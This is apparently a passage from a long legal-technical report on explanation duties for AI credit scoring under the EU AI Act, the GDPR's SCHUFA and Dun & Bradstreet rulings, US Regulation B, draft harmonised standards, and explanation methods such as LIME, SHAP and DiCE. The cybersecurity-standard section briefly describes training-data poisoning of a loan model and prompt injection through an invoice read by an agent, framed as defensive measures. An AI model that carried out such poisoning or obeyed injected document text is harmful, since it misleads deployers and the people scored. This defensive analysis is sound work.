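Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the loan model, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, a delay of 12 months. The aim was to give businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished.

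The postponement covers Articles 11 to 15 and 26, so no provider or deployer has to comply with them yet. Some products may have lighter duties, because the Commission can now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how.

The starting date of Article 86 is less certain. White & Case note that the deferral is limited to Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that basis, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no loan model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have included Article 86 in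 the postponement if they had wanted to.

Article 111 gives the bank a stronger argument. If a high-risk system is already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, "this Regulation" applies to its operators, a term that includes deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The exemption refers to the whole Regulation, not just to Chapter III. Taken literally, it would exempt every bank from Article 86 for any loan model now in service, even after December 2027, as long as the design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

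The wording of Article 111 favours the bank. The applicant could reasonably object, on grounds of purpose, that this reading leaves Article 86 with no effect until December 2027, even though lawmakers kept its start date of August 2026. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would still be safer relying on the GDPR, where it applies.

### Four drafts for four duties

Harmonised standards are voluntary and are meant to supply the technical detail that the Act leaves out. According to the European Commission's guidance, once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, and the burden of proving otherwise shifts to public authorities. A provider that uses no such standard must describe its own solutions in detail under Annex IV.

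The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, with logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity listed separately. In February 2026, a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By the summer, each of the three had its own draft.

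| Draft | Subject | Related provision | Latest public status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 | Still a draft on 3 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | German public enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Submitted to enquiry in May 2026 |

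During the enquiry, national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) labels the logging draft "Not Harmonized". Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists all four as under development. None of them yet gives a provider the presumption of conformity.

EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, gives an idea of how long the rest may take. Its enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes for approval, ETUC reported, but Portail Qualité's July data sheet listed it as published. If the four drafts take a similar time after their enquiries, they could come out in the first half of 2027. The Commission would then have to review them before the December deadline.

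CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the process. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well at enquiry. The drafters then deal with the comments in the next version, so a national body that found a draft too weak on explanation might see its objection addressed only in the second edition.

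### What the drafts cover

Standards bodies sell the full drafts and publish only the opening pages for free. The German body DIN, for example, charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft. The public headings and scope statements show which subjects a draft covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), closely follows the purposes in Article 12. It groups the events to log under hazardous situations, potential substantial modifications, post-market monitoring, and support for deployers who monitor the system. Other headings cover storage, retention, privacy and protection of the logs, but no heading covers explanation.

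The contents page of the human oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the most headings related to explanation. One clause, "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", has sub-clauses on support and training material for the people assigned to oversight. Another includes testing for automation bias. The draft sorts oversight measures into three types that a security team would recognise: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

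Only a scope statement is freely available for the transparency draft. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the website of the EU-backed standards programme StandICT.eu, describes the draft as providing "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems". There is no public information on whether the draft requires outputs to be explained. ISO/IEC already has a specification on explainability, but it is an international document and gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

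The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is the most detailed in its public pages. For each of the five problems in Article 15(5), it has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In the case of data poisoning, those five headings might translate into the following steps for a bank:

1. **Prevent:** restrict who can add repayment records to the training data.
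2. **Detect:** look for batches of records that differ sharply from the rest.
3. **Respond:** stop using the affected model.
4. **Resolve:** remove the false records and retrain.
5. **Control:** limit how far any remaining false records could shift a score.

These examples are only illustrative, but the draft's definitions are public. Detection, for example, can be based on monitoring, on analysis of the system's behaviour or data, or on deviations from expected operation. This matches the baseline approach used in conventional security.

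The draft also has a clause on threats to generative models, but that clause lacks the five sub-headings. Its definitions include prompt injection through documents, such as the supplier's invoice that the company's agent read. The company could use the standard voluntarily, because the draft allows its use for systems that are not high-risk.

The standard's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal, and its testing chapter has a section headed "Acceptance criteria". This goes further than NIST's MEASURE 2.7, which has no threshold. The criteria may still be flexible. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies the choice in its documentation. The introduction also states that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks.

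### Application 5517 under the four drafts

Suppose the refused applicant could see everything that a provider produced under these four standards, and wanted to know why the score was 0.38.

The logs might not even show that version 3.1 returned the score at 10:42. An ordinary refusal by a working model is not a hazard or a substantial modification, so it would have to qualify as an event that helps someone monitor the system. If it did, the entry would show what happened and when, and perhaps the input. The entry would be evidence for an explanation, which someone would still have to produce. With the input and a copy of the model, an expert could rerun the application with smaller debts and see whether the score rose.

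The cybersecurity file would contain an answer to the applicant's question only if an attack had affected the score. For example, if someone had poisoned the training data with false records of defaults from the applicant's postcode, an honest explanation would have to include the security team's findings. Otherwise, the file could at best rule out some of the attacks the provider had considered.

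The human oversight material would probably be more useful, since a tool that helps a loan officer interpret a score could also help the officer explain it. But the draft is about supporting overseers, whose needs may differ from an applicant's. An officer may understand that a score is a probability of repayment from a model with 40 inputs, while the applicant may need to hear about two of those inputs in ordinary language. The transparency standard might also help, depending on its final requirements.

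None of the four is aimed at the applicant. The scope statements of all three parts of prEN 18229 name providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but Article 86 requires deployers to give the explanation. The ten areas in the European Commission's request do not include explanations to affected people either. A bank will therefore have a detailed European standard to follow on data poisoning, but no guidance for its letters to refused applicants beyond Article 86's requirement that explanations be "clear and meaningful".

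### Does Article 13 require an explainable model?

Article 13 can be read as requiring only good instructions or as requiring explainable outputs. Suppose two suppliers offer the bank the same black-box model, with the same excellent manual covering what the score means, how accurate it is for different groups, and which applicants it handles badly. Supplier A's version displays only a score, while Supplier B's also lists the factors that lowered each applicant's score. Both suppliers comply under the first reading, but Supplier A does not comply under the second.

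The structure of the article favours the stricter reading. Its first paragraph covers how the provider designs and develops the system, and its second covers instructions, so the first would add almost nothing if a good manual were enough. The instructions must also describe the "technical measures" that help deployers interpret outputs, and Annex IV requires an assessment of the measures needed for this purpose. Both provisions suggest that lawmakers expected providers to build something into the system.

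The German technology association VDE takes a similar view in its *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). VDE says explainability supports transparency by making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers, and concludes that the Act requires "clear explanations". VDE sells consulting on AI compliance, so it has some interest in a demanding reading of the Act. Its article does not discuss the qualifying words in Article 13.

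The Act's qualifying words are the main support for the looser reading, under which not every high-risk system must be able to explain its outputs. Transparency has to be "sufficient" and of "an appropriate type and degree". The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide explanatory information "where applicable", which implies that some lawful high-risk systems have no such ability. Annex III also covers remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, where developers commonly use deep neural networks. For remote biometric identification, the Act adds logging and a check by two people but does not require an interpretable model.

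Whether Supplier A's manual is enough also depends on what "interpret" means. NIST uses it to mean understanding an output's meaning in context. The manual could make that possible, because a loan officer who has read it will know what 0.38 means and when to distrust it. If interpreting an output means knowing which facts produced it, no manual can be enough, because a supplier writes the manual before anyone has submitted application 5517.

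Article 86 offers a good practical argument for the stricter reading, since a bank cannot explain a decision to an applicant without information from its supplier. The textual argument is weak because Article 13 ties the appropriate degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 26, which is in Section 3, is more helpful to Supplier A's critics. It requires the bank to assign competent people to oversight, and Article 14 requires that they be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation". An officer who sees only a score has little basis for deciding that an applicant is an exception.

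The text supports a position between the two readings. Article 13 does not require a readable model, and the words "where applicable" make it hard to argue that every high-risk system must explain each output. But it requires more than a good manual, because the system's design must let deployers interpret outputs well enough for their task. For a loan officer who can override refusals, that probably means information about the individual case, so Supplier A would be taking a risk. Supplier B would not automatically be safe either, because if its list of factors were unfaithful to the model, officers would misinterpret scores with more confidence than before.

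The guidelines that the Commission must issue on applying Articles 8 to 15 could narrow the dispute, as could prEN 18229-2. If the final version of the standard accepted good instructions as sufficient and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, Supplier A would benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority that wanted more would have to show that the system or the standard fell short of the Act. Article 79 allows for the latter, since it lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the reasons a system may fail to comply.

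## A refused loan: what the applicant must be told

Suppose a bank's software automatically refuses a loan application, and the loan officer who later opens the file changes nothing. In the EU, the applicant can rely on the GDPR, regardless of when the AI Act's requirements take effect. In the United States, the applicant can rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. Both EU and US rules require an explanation, but a letter that satisfies one set of rules may not satisfy the other.

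### Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

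Article 15(1)(h) requires an organisation that makes such decisions to give the applicant, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The organisation normally has one month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information without a request.

Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The GDPR uses the word "explanation" in this context only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

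### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy their scores from credit agencies. SCHUFA, a German agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and passes the results to its business customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to see her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

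If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected that result in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

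If the bank had bought its 0.38 score from an agency, the agency would therefore owe the applicant information about the logic. The law is less clear if the bank calculates the score itself and an officer approves each refusal. The judgment concerned three parties, and a bank that built its own model can't claim not to know how it works. But if its officers almost never depart from the score, the bank will find it hard to argue that a human made the decision. If an officer really does decide, these GDPR rights don't apply, and Article 86 of the AI Act becomes more important because it has no "solely automated" condition.

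### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. D&B had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court considered this too little for her to understand the result.

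That decision was final, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce it. The city thought D&B had done enough, although D&B had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data that D&B had processed, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
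- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

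In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. A complicated model does not excuse the organisation from this duty.

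The right exists to let people contest the decision, so the CJEU concluded that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK could have received the full formula, checked the arithmetic and still not known what to object to. The expert's first and third items would have been more useful to her, because they would have shown whether D&B had the wrong address or had rated her badly for her age.

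The judgment also says that, for this kind of profiling, a national court could find it sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation such as "you would have passed with less debt" is easy to understand and helps with a new application. But it is slightly at odds with the rest of the ruling because it does not describe a procedure or mention the other data in the model. Since the judgment says only that a national court could accept such an explanation, it is risky to treat one counterfactual sentence as always enough.

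Because of the word "actually", D&B's explanation has to be faithful to how it reached the real assessment, and has to cover why that assessment differed from the score it sent CK. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum or give CK a right to see other people's scores. It left the details to the Vienna court, more than five years after CK had won a final decision.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

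D&B's objection about trade secrets did not defeat the right. According to the judgment, an organisation that considers some of the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so a judge could examine the comparison scores that the expert wanted even if CK could not.

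Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because an authority or court must weigh the applicant's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy in each case. A company can still withhold its exact weights from an applicant if the authority or court agrees, but it can no longer make that decision alone, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

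### Pending changes to the GDPR

Neither article has changed so far. The Digital Omnibus came in two parts, and only the one on AI has become law. The other would amend the GDPR, but it had not reached negotiations between the EU institutions by October 2026 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Parliament expects to settle its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

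The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to say that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would remove a prohibition that has only limited exceptions. The first draft of the member states' position dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept a smaller change. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for the bank to refuse application 5517 automatically, but would not reduce what the bank had to explain afterwards.

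The same draft would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests if they can show an abusive intention, for example because the person offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. The Commission's original wording was broader and treated the use of access rights for purposes other than data protection as abuse. Under that wording, a bank might have tried to refuse or charge for a request from an applicant who wanted an explanation mainly to get the loan.

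### Specific reasons under Regulation B

A US lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they may ask for them within 60 days. These rules apply whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

The lender must give specific reasons and include every principal one. Regulation B rejects two common answers: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the lender used a credit agency's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately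 requires it to disclose that score and the key factors behind it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any, so a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. A commentary published by JD Supra, a legal news service, pointed out that buying the model from someone else does not excuse the lender.

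The second circular concerned the sample form in Regulation B, which has a checklist of common reasons. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), a lender may not choose the closest item on the list if the real reason is different or more specific. For example, if a lender closed a credit line because of the kinds of shops a customer used, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

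### The circulars have gone, but the duty remains

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* confirms that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the agency did not single them out as wrong. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, reports the agency's general position that no one should rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that the agency should reissue lawful guidance only where doing so reduces compliance burdens. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

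Withdrawing guidance does not change a statute or a regulation. Lenders still have to give specific, principal reasons, and applicants can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most of what the circulars said follows from the statute and regulation themselves. Regulation B has no exception for complex models, and its appendix already says that ticking the closest item on the form is not enough if the lender used a different factor. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in consumer cases.

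The circular's withdrawal matters more for post hoc explanations, which Regulation B does not mention. Without the circular, there is no federal statement that lenders must validate these explanations. A lender that doesn't validate them still takes a risk, because a faulty method can put the wrong factor in the letter, and the lender will then have failed to state its actual reason.

### Two duties compared

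| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Regulation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with significant effects, including scores that lenders rely on heavily | Any refusal of credit |
| Who must explain | Whoever makes the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The lender |
| When | Within a month of a request, with a possible extension | Within 30 days of a complete application, or of a request for reasons |
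| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The principal reasons for this refusal |
| Not enough | A complex formula or an account of every step | A failed score or an internal policy |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them against the right of access | No exception, but no need to reveal how factors counted |

The American duty is narrower than the EU one and easier to check, because an auditor can compare the factors in a letter with those that lowered the score. In the EU, a court has to judge whether an explanation is intelligible and complete enough, and two courts could reasonably disagree. But the EU duty is more useful to the applicant, since someone who knows how the bank used their data can challenge the method as well as the facts.

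### Four letters about application 5517

The following letters use the logistic regression described earlier. This one would fail under Regulation B:

> Your application scored 0.38 on our credit scoring system. The minimum is 0.50, so we cannot offer you a loan.

It is true, but a failed score is one of the answers that Regulation B rejects. A passing letter could be just as short:

> We have refused your application. Our principal reasons are that your debts are too high relative to your income and you have missed a payment on another loan.

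Both reasons are specific, and both are factors the model scored. The bank would also have to add a standard notice about discrimination and name the responsible federal agency. The letter discussed under NIST's four principles would probably fail because it left out the missed payment, which was enough on its own to change the result. With a more complex model, different methods of picking the principal reasons can give different answers.

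Under the GDPR, this reply to an access request would fail:

> We calculated z = b₀ − 0.04 × (debts as a percentage of income) − 0.70 × (missed payments) + …. The attached table lists the remaining terms. We then converted z into a probability using 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Your result was 0.38.

Even with a complete table, this is the bare formula that the CJEU rejected. A statistician could reconstruct the decision from it, but most applicants could not. The following reply should pass:

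> Our software refused your application automatically. It used the records of past customers to estimate how likely you are to repay, given your income, debts and repayment history. High debts relative to income and missed payments both lower the estimate. Your estimate was 38 per cent, and we require at least 50. You would have passed if your debts had been 32 per cent of your income instead of 45, or if our records had not shown a missed payment. You may contest this decision, give us your view of it and ask a member of staff to review it.

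This tells the applicant which data the bank used, how it used them and what would have changed the result. The figure of 32 per cent follows from the model because 13 points less debt would add 13 × 0.04 = 0.52 to the log-odds, and the applicant was 0.49 short. An applicant who had never missed a payment would also know which data to dispute.

The same letter includes both principal reasons, so it would probably satisfy Regulation B if the standard US notices were added. The short American letter would not satisfy the GDPR, because it does not say that software made the decision or explain how the bank got from the applicant's data to a refusal.

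The longer letter also reveals part of the model. A competitor who knew that the bank used logistic regression could divide 0.49 by 13 and estimate the weight on debt at about 0.038, close to the true 0.04. If the bank considered that weight a trade secret, it could leave out the score, but the applicant can request the score as personal data. Otherwise, the bank would have to make its case for secrecy to the authority or court.

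### The security log of the same refusal

The bank's log for application 5517 might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 10:42:07.114 | Customer session 88213 submits application 5517; login valid, network address recorded |
| 10:42:07.352 | Scoring model version 3.1 receives the application; integrity check passed |
| 10:42:07.401 | Model returns 0.38; cut-off 0.50; outcome "refuse" |
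| 10:42:09.020 | System sends refusal letter |
| 10:43:11.760 | Loan officer's account opens the file; no changes made |

The log would probably satisfy a security team, because it identifies the accounts, the model version and the order of events, and shows no sign of tampering. But the only ground for refusal it records is a score below the cut-off, which does not count as a reason under Regulation B. It also does not record which data the model used or how, so it does not meet the GDPR duty either.

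If the bank logged every input, weight and product and sent that record to the applicant, it would still not satisfy the GDPR, because the CJEU does not accept a detailed description of all the steps as an explanation. Nor would the record satisfy Regulation B unless the bank also stated the principal reasons for the refusal.

A log is more useful for checking whether an explanation is true than for providing one. In CK's case, a reliable record of what D&B had calculated and sent to the phone operator would have helped the Vienna court establish which assessment led to the refusal. D&B would still have had to explain that assessment to CK in words she could understand.

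## Attribution and counterfactual methods tested against the AI Act

A bank that uses a black-box loan model has to find out why the model refused an applicant before it can explain the refusal honestly in writing. Two kinds of post hoc method can help. Feature attribution methods, such as the widely known LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the score. Counterfactual search looks for a small change in those facts that would have reversed the decision. The AI Act names neither kind, so the bank has to judge whether a method meets Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86.

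### One applicant and four predictions

Suppose another bank uses a neural network to estimate the risk of default, and refuses anyone who scores above 0.45. A high score counts against the applicant here, unlike in application 5517. An applicant with a low income and heavy debts scores 0.70.

To work out what each fact contributed, the bank needs a reference applicant for comparison. It picks one with an average income and small debts, whose risk is 0.30. The network returns 0.42 for the real applicant's income combined with the reference applicant's debts, and 0.50 for the real debts combined with the reference income.

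Income alone therefore adds 0.12 and debt alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.40. The extra 0.08 arises because, in this model, debt raises the risk more for people who earn less. An attribution method has to divide that 0.08 between income and debt somehow.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that even a complicated model may be roughly linear close to one case. The method has five steps:

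1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model that uses only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

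In the loan example, "removing" a fact means replacing it with the reference value, so there are only four possible copies. If each replaced fact halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model gives income 0.17 and debt 0.25. A smaller σ moves these shares towards 0.20 and 0.28, and a larger one towards 0.16 and 0.24. Nothing about the applicant or the network determines which σ the bank should use. The fitted model also puts the applicant's risk at 0.69, while the network puts it at 0.70.

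Despite these small discrepancies, LIME can be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, almost all of them about atheism. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure. They acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, although users can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies of it.

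### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

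F is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of inputs that excludes i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The first bracket weights these changes so that their sum is i's average contribution over every order in which the bank could swap in the applicant's values.

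With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

- Income: ½ × (0.42 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.16
- Debt: ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.42) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.40, the whole difference between the two applicants. Income and debt each get half of the extra 0.08.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive method has three properties: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing input gets no share, and an input doesn't lose share if the model changes so that the input contributes more. This result is the main theoretical argument for preferring SHAP, which uses that method. LIME can break the first property, as it did above when it arrived at 0.69.

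However, the exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it must test each of n inputs with all 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups of the others. With 20 inputs, there are 524,288 groups per input. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of groups. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if it used every group.

### Another reference applicant

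Suppose the bank had chosen a different reference applicant, B, who earns more and owes more than the first. B's risk is also 0.30.

| | Reference A | Reference B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference applicant's own risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| With only the real applicant's income | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| With only the real applicant's debt | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| With both | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shapley share of income | 0.16 | 0.29 |
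| Shapley share of debt | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The applicant, the network and the refusal are unchanged, but the main reason is now income. Both calculations are correct. One explains why the applicant is riskier than A, and the other why the applicant is riskier than B. A lender that has to state its principal reasons could list either reason first.

SHAP software often averages the shares over many reference applicants, which *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes as more accurate than using a single one. Averaging over A and B gives 0.225 for income and 0.175 for debt. This is less arbitrary than choosing one person, but the bank still has to decide whom to include. For example, comparing an applicant with all past applicants will give different shares from comparing them with only those the bank approved.

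An attribution method also has to define what it means for an input to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common definitions. The marginal version replaces the absent input with values from reference applicants, even if this produces an unrealistic combination such as a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The conditional version averages only over applicants who share the known input values. The two agree only when the inputs are independent, which income and debt rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but suggested assuming independence to simplify the calculation, so two programs described as computing SHAP values may compute different quantities.

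### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions with counterfactuals. To find one, a program looks for an altered applicant x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y′. The second is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The program raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

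In the loan example, the simplest check is to change one fact at a time to A's value. Changing the debt lowers the risk to 0.42, and the bank approves the loan. Changing the income lowers the risk only to 0.50, and the bank still refuses.

The applicant could not have worked this out from the Shapley shares, which divide up a difference and do not predict the effect of changing one input. Removing the debt also removes all of the extra 0.08, but SHAP had assigned half of that to income. Subtracting only debt's share from the score gives 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46, which is just above the cut-off and wrongly suggests that smaller debts would not have been enough.

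Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered application. But many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and the distance measure largely determines which one the program finds. Wachter and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. For a student with a previous grade average of 2.7, using plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with an average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. Dividing each change by how much that input usually varies gave a sensible counterfactual, with a higher entrance exam score and the same grades.

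The better measure also showed that the model depended on race. The counterfactuals for both Black students in the example required them to be white as well as to have higher exam scores. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced DiCE in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. DiCE produces a set of different counterfactuals, so a loan applicant who can't earn more may see an option to borrow less. It starts its search from random points. Because it changes each input separately, it can suggest getting another degree while becoming younger. Users can rule out some of these suggestions by setting limits.

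A bank also has to choose which counterfactuals to send. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that tells a woman to earn more, stay longer in her job and ask for a smaller loan. Her letter would be accurate, but it would hide that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

### Ten methods scored against four articles

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank methods like these by how well they suit the Act. They chose ten that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. Besides LIME, SHAP and DiCE, these include:

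- **Anchors**, which finds a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output
- **CEM**, which looks for the smallest set of present or absent features that accounts for the output
- **PDP and ICE**, which plot how the output changes as one input varies
- **decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP**, which imitate the black box with readable rules

Each method received a score from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The properties were then weighted for each article of the Act, based on a reading of what the article demands. A required property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.

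| Property | Art. 86 | Arts. 13–14 | Art. 11 and Annex IV | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Faithfulness:* names only factors that matter | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| *Faithfulness:* misses no factor that matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| *Faithfulness:* covers the full rationale | – | 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| *Robustness:* is stable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
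| *Robustness:* resists manipulation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| *Complexity:* uses few factors | 1 | – | – | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| *Complexity:* is detailed | – | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

For each group of properties p, the score is a weighted average:

wₚ = Σ (weight × mark ÷ 5) / Σ weight

The overall score is the plain average of wₚ over the groups that the article requires. For SHAP under Articles 13 and 14, this gives:

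- Faithfulness: (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / 2.5 = 2.2 / 2.5 = 0.88
- Robustness: (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.80
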